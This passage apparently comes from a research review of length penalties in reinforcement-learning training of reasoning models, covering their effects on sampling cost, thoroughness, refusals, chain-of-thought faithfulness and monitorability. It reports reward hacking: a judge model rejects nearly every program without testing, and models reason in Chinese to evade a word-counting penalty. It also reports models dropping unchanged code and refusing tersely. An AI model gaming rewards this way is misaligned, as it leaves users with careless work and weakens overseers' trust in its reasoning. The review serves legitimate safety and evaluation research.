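expected number = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

where p is the success rate. The result is 3 at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and 100 at 1%. *DAPO* moves on to another problem instead of persisting, so the formula doesn't give its cost directly. The paper also warns that published training curves usually count updates, and a recipe with dynamic sampling may do five times as much sampling per update as its baseline.

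Some wasted sampling can be avoided. Before generating any answers, *Act Only When It Pays* (2025) skips problems that are likely to be uninformative. This cut the compute used for sampling by up to half compared with dynamic sampling, with similar accuracy. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops at the first correct answer. If it finds none, it reuses an earlier correct answer to the same problem when one is available.

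Filtering answers within a group adds relatively little training time when the answers are short. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) tested a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Generating answers in large batches cut the time per token by a factor of 21, while the update ran out of memory beyond 32 answers per processor. Generating 64 answers and training on 16 was therefore efficient, and across six settings this kind of selection reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. Generating more than 128 answers made results worse for a given training time. With long reasoning, generation takes up most of the training time, so extra answers add more to the total. Shrivastava and colleagues nevertheless put GFPO's extra training time at only 7%, perhaps because shorter responses offset much of the time needed to generate larger groups.

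The answers the filter keeps also affect how widely the policy explores. Xu and colleagues got their best results by keeping answers from both ends of the reward range. They warn that keeping only the highest-scoring answers can seriously harm performance, because the policy no longer learns what to avoid. Ranking by reward per token comes close to keeping only the highest-scoring answers.

Researchers often measure exploration by entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many continuations. *GRPODropout* (2026) shows that an update tends to lower entropy when the answers with high advantages were already likely under the policy. A filter that sets some advantages to zero changes that relationship, so it can help preserve entropy or reduce it faster. In the group of eight, if longer answers are less likely, GRPO would lower entropy and GFPO would raise it slightly.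 If the right and wrong answers were swapped, these effects would reverse.

Measuring entropy can fail to reveal that a model is losing a particular method of solving problems. If the method takes 4,000 tokens and the filter never keeps an answer that long, training never reinforces it, however often it succeeds.

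## What shortening does to thoroughness, refusals and faithfulness

Most studies of length penalties report the tokens saved and the accuracy on mathematics. People also use these models to proofread, edit code and explain decisions, and expect them to refuse dangerous requests. Scores on competition problems are a poor measure of how well a model does these things. There is less evidence on how length penalties affect them, and it comes mostly from small models and partly conflicts.

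### Shortcuts on tasks outside the training set

*side effects of length penalty in rl*, a 2026 LessWrong post on experiments by Luc Feron and a co-author, covers several of these effects. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. They also tested distilled Qwen models from an earlier paper.

Chat quality did not change, but the score on a spelling check fell from 94% to 84%. On a refactoring task, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, the model left out unchanged code. A programmer may prefer the shorter reply, but a script that overwrites the old file with it would delete the omitted code.

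Feron and a co-author found none of the side effects too concerning. That seems fair for a chat assistant, whose user can ask for the missing part, but less so for an agent that edits files unattended.

Nothing in the training rewarded careless proofreading, so these habits must have carried over from mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer as a benefit. Its models learned to compress their reasoning in one domain, such as mathematics, and then wrote less on all tasks. Average length fell by 20% to 40%, with similar or better accuracy. The method shortens a response only when the model has already mastered the problem and the response exceeds a safe length taken from the model's own correct solutions.

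Both results could come from the same mechanism. In mathematics, an answer that skips a necessary step is usually wrong and earns no reward, which limits how much the policy can cut. If the policy also learns to be brief when proofreading, no correctness check limits what it leaves out. Gating a length penalty on correctness therefore protects only the tasks in the training set.

Thoroughness can also disappear without a length penalty. In one run in *Beyond the Verdict*, a model that judges computer programs earned reward only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its average tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to below one. Training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%.

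The final reward depends mostly on evidence. The model gets 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 for supplying an input that breaks it. With this reward, the continuous length penalty described earlier reduced success by only about three points. Rewarding the results of careful work seems a better safeguard than relying on the model to stay careful under a length penalty.

Thoroughness also includes recognising when a question has no answer. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the accompanying text cannot answer, using models trained with L1, the method that rewards the model for meeting a token target. After DeepScaleR was trained on exact targets, the share of these questions it recognised as unanswerable fell from 51.0% to 34.6%, and its reasoning on them shrank from 1,125 tokens to 395. With Qwen3-8B, the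 share rose from 75.8% to 79.0%, although the reasoning also got shorter. DeepScaleR, the smaller model, may have needed the extra text to check the passage, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

### More refusals in one study, fewer in another

The LessWrong experiments also produced more terse, flat refusals on tasks involving fraud or deception. The reward cannot have reinforced this directly, because refusing to solve a maths problem earned nothing. A terse refusal does little harm when somebody wants help with a scam, but more when somebody wants to understand a scam in order to avoid it.

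Zeng and colleagues found the opposite change. They gave models 400 harmful prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to label each response safe or unsafe. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and the average length of its reasoning on these prompts.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 682 |
| L1, exact target | 58.8% | 553 |
| L1, maximum target | 58.0% | 505 |
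| TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning | 65.3% | 500 |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 880 |
| Preference training for short, good responses | 65.0% | 648 |

With 400 prompts, a ten-point difference is about three standard errors, so L1's loss is probably real. The falls of three or four points for TokenSkip and preference training could be due to chance. Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 90% of a sample of 513 judgements, so labelling errors also add a little uncertainty.

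Length alone does not seem to explain the loss in the table. TokenSkip and L1 with a maximum target produced reasoning of almost the same length, but their safety scores differ by seven points. Telling the model to be concise made its reasoning on these prompts longer, and the score still fell. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested a merged model, made by averaging the weights of different models. Its reasoning on harmful prompts was 84% shorter than the original model's, but it gave safe responses more often (75.2% against 71.5%).

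Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training for brevity may overwrite weights set by earlier safety training, or it may remove the passages in which a model considers whether a request is harmful. The comparison with TokenSkip favours the first explanation, because TokenSkip removed the same amount of text but did much less damage. The second remains possible, because L1 and TokenSkip may remove different passages.

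The baseline is also a problem because L1's models had both a length reward and extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, while the models Zeng and colleagues compared them with had neither. They cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals, so some of the ten points may come from the maths training. Training on the same problems without the length reward would separate the two effects.

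This result may conflict less with the LessWrong result than it appears to. Llama Guard gives the same label to a curt refusal and a careful, harmless answer, so its score doesn't measure whether refusals became terser. The studies also used different models, rewards and prompts. A model might refuse requests for help with fraud more bluntly and still comply more often with other harmful requests. Together, the studies show that refusal behaviour can shift after training that didn't target it, but developers can't rely on them to predict the direction of the shift.

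Preference training might avoid the loss. Zeng and colleagues trained models on pairs of responses in which the preferred one was both shorter and better. This shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on ordinary benchmarks by 19.3%. On two other models, the share of safe responses rose by 4.3 and 10.7 percentage points. But the reduction in length was modest, and on two sets of AIME problems the trained Qwen3-8B's output was about 5% and 7% longer than the original model's.

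### Why researchers disagree about faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right. *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that faithfulness rose under a length penalty, contrary to earlier work. A length penalty encourages a model to leave information out, which could be expected to make its reasoning less faithful. The conflict may come partly from how researchers measure faithfulness.

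The rise appeared in a hint test on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, explain how tests of this kind work. The researcher asks a question and records the answer. The researcher then asks it again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably influenced it, and a judge model checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The score is

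faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Training can change both numbers in this ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those cases, for a faithfulness score of 30%. After training, it switches on only 100 and mentions the hint in 40, so the score rises to 40%. If a researcher divided by all 1,000 questions instead, the score would fall from 6% to 4%. Two careful studies could therefore report opposite results from similar behaviour.

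Other tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Another makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes.

These tests often contradict the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava applied them to chains of thought that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. The three-dots test counted more than 20% of them as faithful in many settings and up to 60% in one. The unlearning test counted at least half as faithful for one three-billion-parameter model on every task and hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought is a compressed account of a much larger computation, so an omission may make it incomplete but not false.

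A length penalty could raise faithfulness scores that measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning, because it removes text that doesn't affect the answer. But shorter reasoning also has less room to mention everything that influenced the answer, so scores based on such mentions might fall. In the LessWrong experiments, however, a score of this second kind rose.

Zaman and Srivastava's abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, which seems to count against shortening. However, their experiment varied the number of responses sampled per question, not the length of the reasoning. For one model and one type of hint, the probability that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. This supports their point about incompleteness but doesn't show what a length penalty would do. They also cite a more relevant finding from James Chua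 and Owain Evans, that models trained to reason at length do better on the hint test, although those models differ from ordinary ones in much more than length.

The judge is another source of error. Zaman and Srivastava checked theirs by hand and found that it was right 36% of the time when it reported a mention (precision) and found 31% of the real mentions (recall). Their main findings held up in a stricter subset that did not rely on the judge. But a change of a few points after training would mean very little if measured with a judge like that, particularly since shorter reasoning might be easier or harder to judge accurately.

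### Eleven falls in fifteen settings

The widest test so far is *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim et al., October 2026). It studied three models and three reinforcement learning methods that put pressure on the length of a model's output but not on its content: token limits, length penalties and set lengths.

Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings. If shortening had no effect and faithfulness were equally likely to rise or fall in each setting, 11 or more falls would occur about 6% of the time. The count therefore suggests that shortening reduces faithfulness but doesn't establish it. The 6% figure also assumes that the settings are independent, but they share models and methods. The count doesn't reflect how large each fall was.

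Most of the loss came from answers becoming less consistent. Inconsistency makes a model less reliable and its reasoning a poorer guide to what it will do. But this is a different fault from reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached an answer, and it may need a different remedy. Training that made answers more consistent might recover much of the loss without making the reasoning longer.

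In one case, faithfulness rose even though the reasoning was 65% shorter. So heavy compression doesn't have to reduce faithfulness, and a developer who sees faithfulness fall has reason to try another method before giving up on shorter reasoning. But most of the other results are negative, so this case is a poor basis for predicting the effect of compression.

Shortening also had mixed effects on how well outside readers could use the reasoning to oversee a model, with no harm in some cases. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe earlier work as testing one length penalty at a time. One study found no consistent effect on oversight, and another found the expected harm in toy tasks. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored better on a measure of this kind of oversight when trained with a 4,096-token limit than with an 8,192-token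 limit.

One of the earlier studies also found an unexpected form of reward hacking. Its penalty counted words, and the models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese text usually has no spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would count very few words in a long passage. Counting tokens instead would close that loophole. A language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's would also discourage the behavior, but it would add another term to the reward.

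### From small models to deployed systems

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and much of the training used only mathematics. The side effects could therefore be larger or smaller in a commercial system.

The side effects of training for shorter responses could look larger when the training covers only a narrow set of tasks. If every update comes from a maths problem, nothing corrects a model that starts to skip lines of code. Developers of large systems train on many kinds of tasks, often with separate training for safety, and some of those tasks would penalise skipping code.

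The loss of safety could look smaller in weak models because they give fewer safe responses to begin with. L1 barely changed the share of safe responses in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that Zeng and colleagues tested, but those models started at only 21.5% and 30.5%. The ten-point loss appeared in Qwen3-8B, which started at 68.8%. Zeng and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B-Preview, after a different kind of training had halved the length of its reasoning on harmful prompts. Its share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%. This single comparison gives no sign that the problem disappears in larger models.

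Evidence from much larger models is indirect. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active per token. Its training included a linear length penalty and produced more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks, on tasks that included programming, science, web search and office work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A length penalty is therefore compatible with a high refusal rate. But Beam also had reinforcement learning for safety, which could have repaired any damage from the penalty, and there is no matching run without the penalty to show whether it did any.

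Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in which such damage initially escaped notice. In April 2026, the company added a prompt instruction that limited its programming agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

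In a similar earlier case, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium in March because its tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users reported that the agent seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change a month later.

Neither case involved a length penalty in training, and other changes to the product overlapped with both, so they don't show how much thoroughness a model of that size would lose under a penalty. But they make it harder to dismiss the small-model results by arguing that a large developer would have noticed a problem. In the LessWrong experiments, too, general chat quality stayed the same while a specific skill got worse.

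The small experiments are therefore most useful as a guide to what to test. They show that a length penalty on correct maths answers can change proofreading, code editing and refusals, so those behaviours are worth checking in any model trained to be brief. They don't establish the size of the effect in a large model or, for refusals, even its direction. To measure that, a developer would need to train two versions of the same large model on the same mix of tasks, one with the length term and one without, and compare them on tests that count omissions as mistakes.
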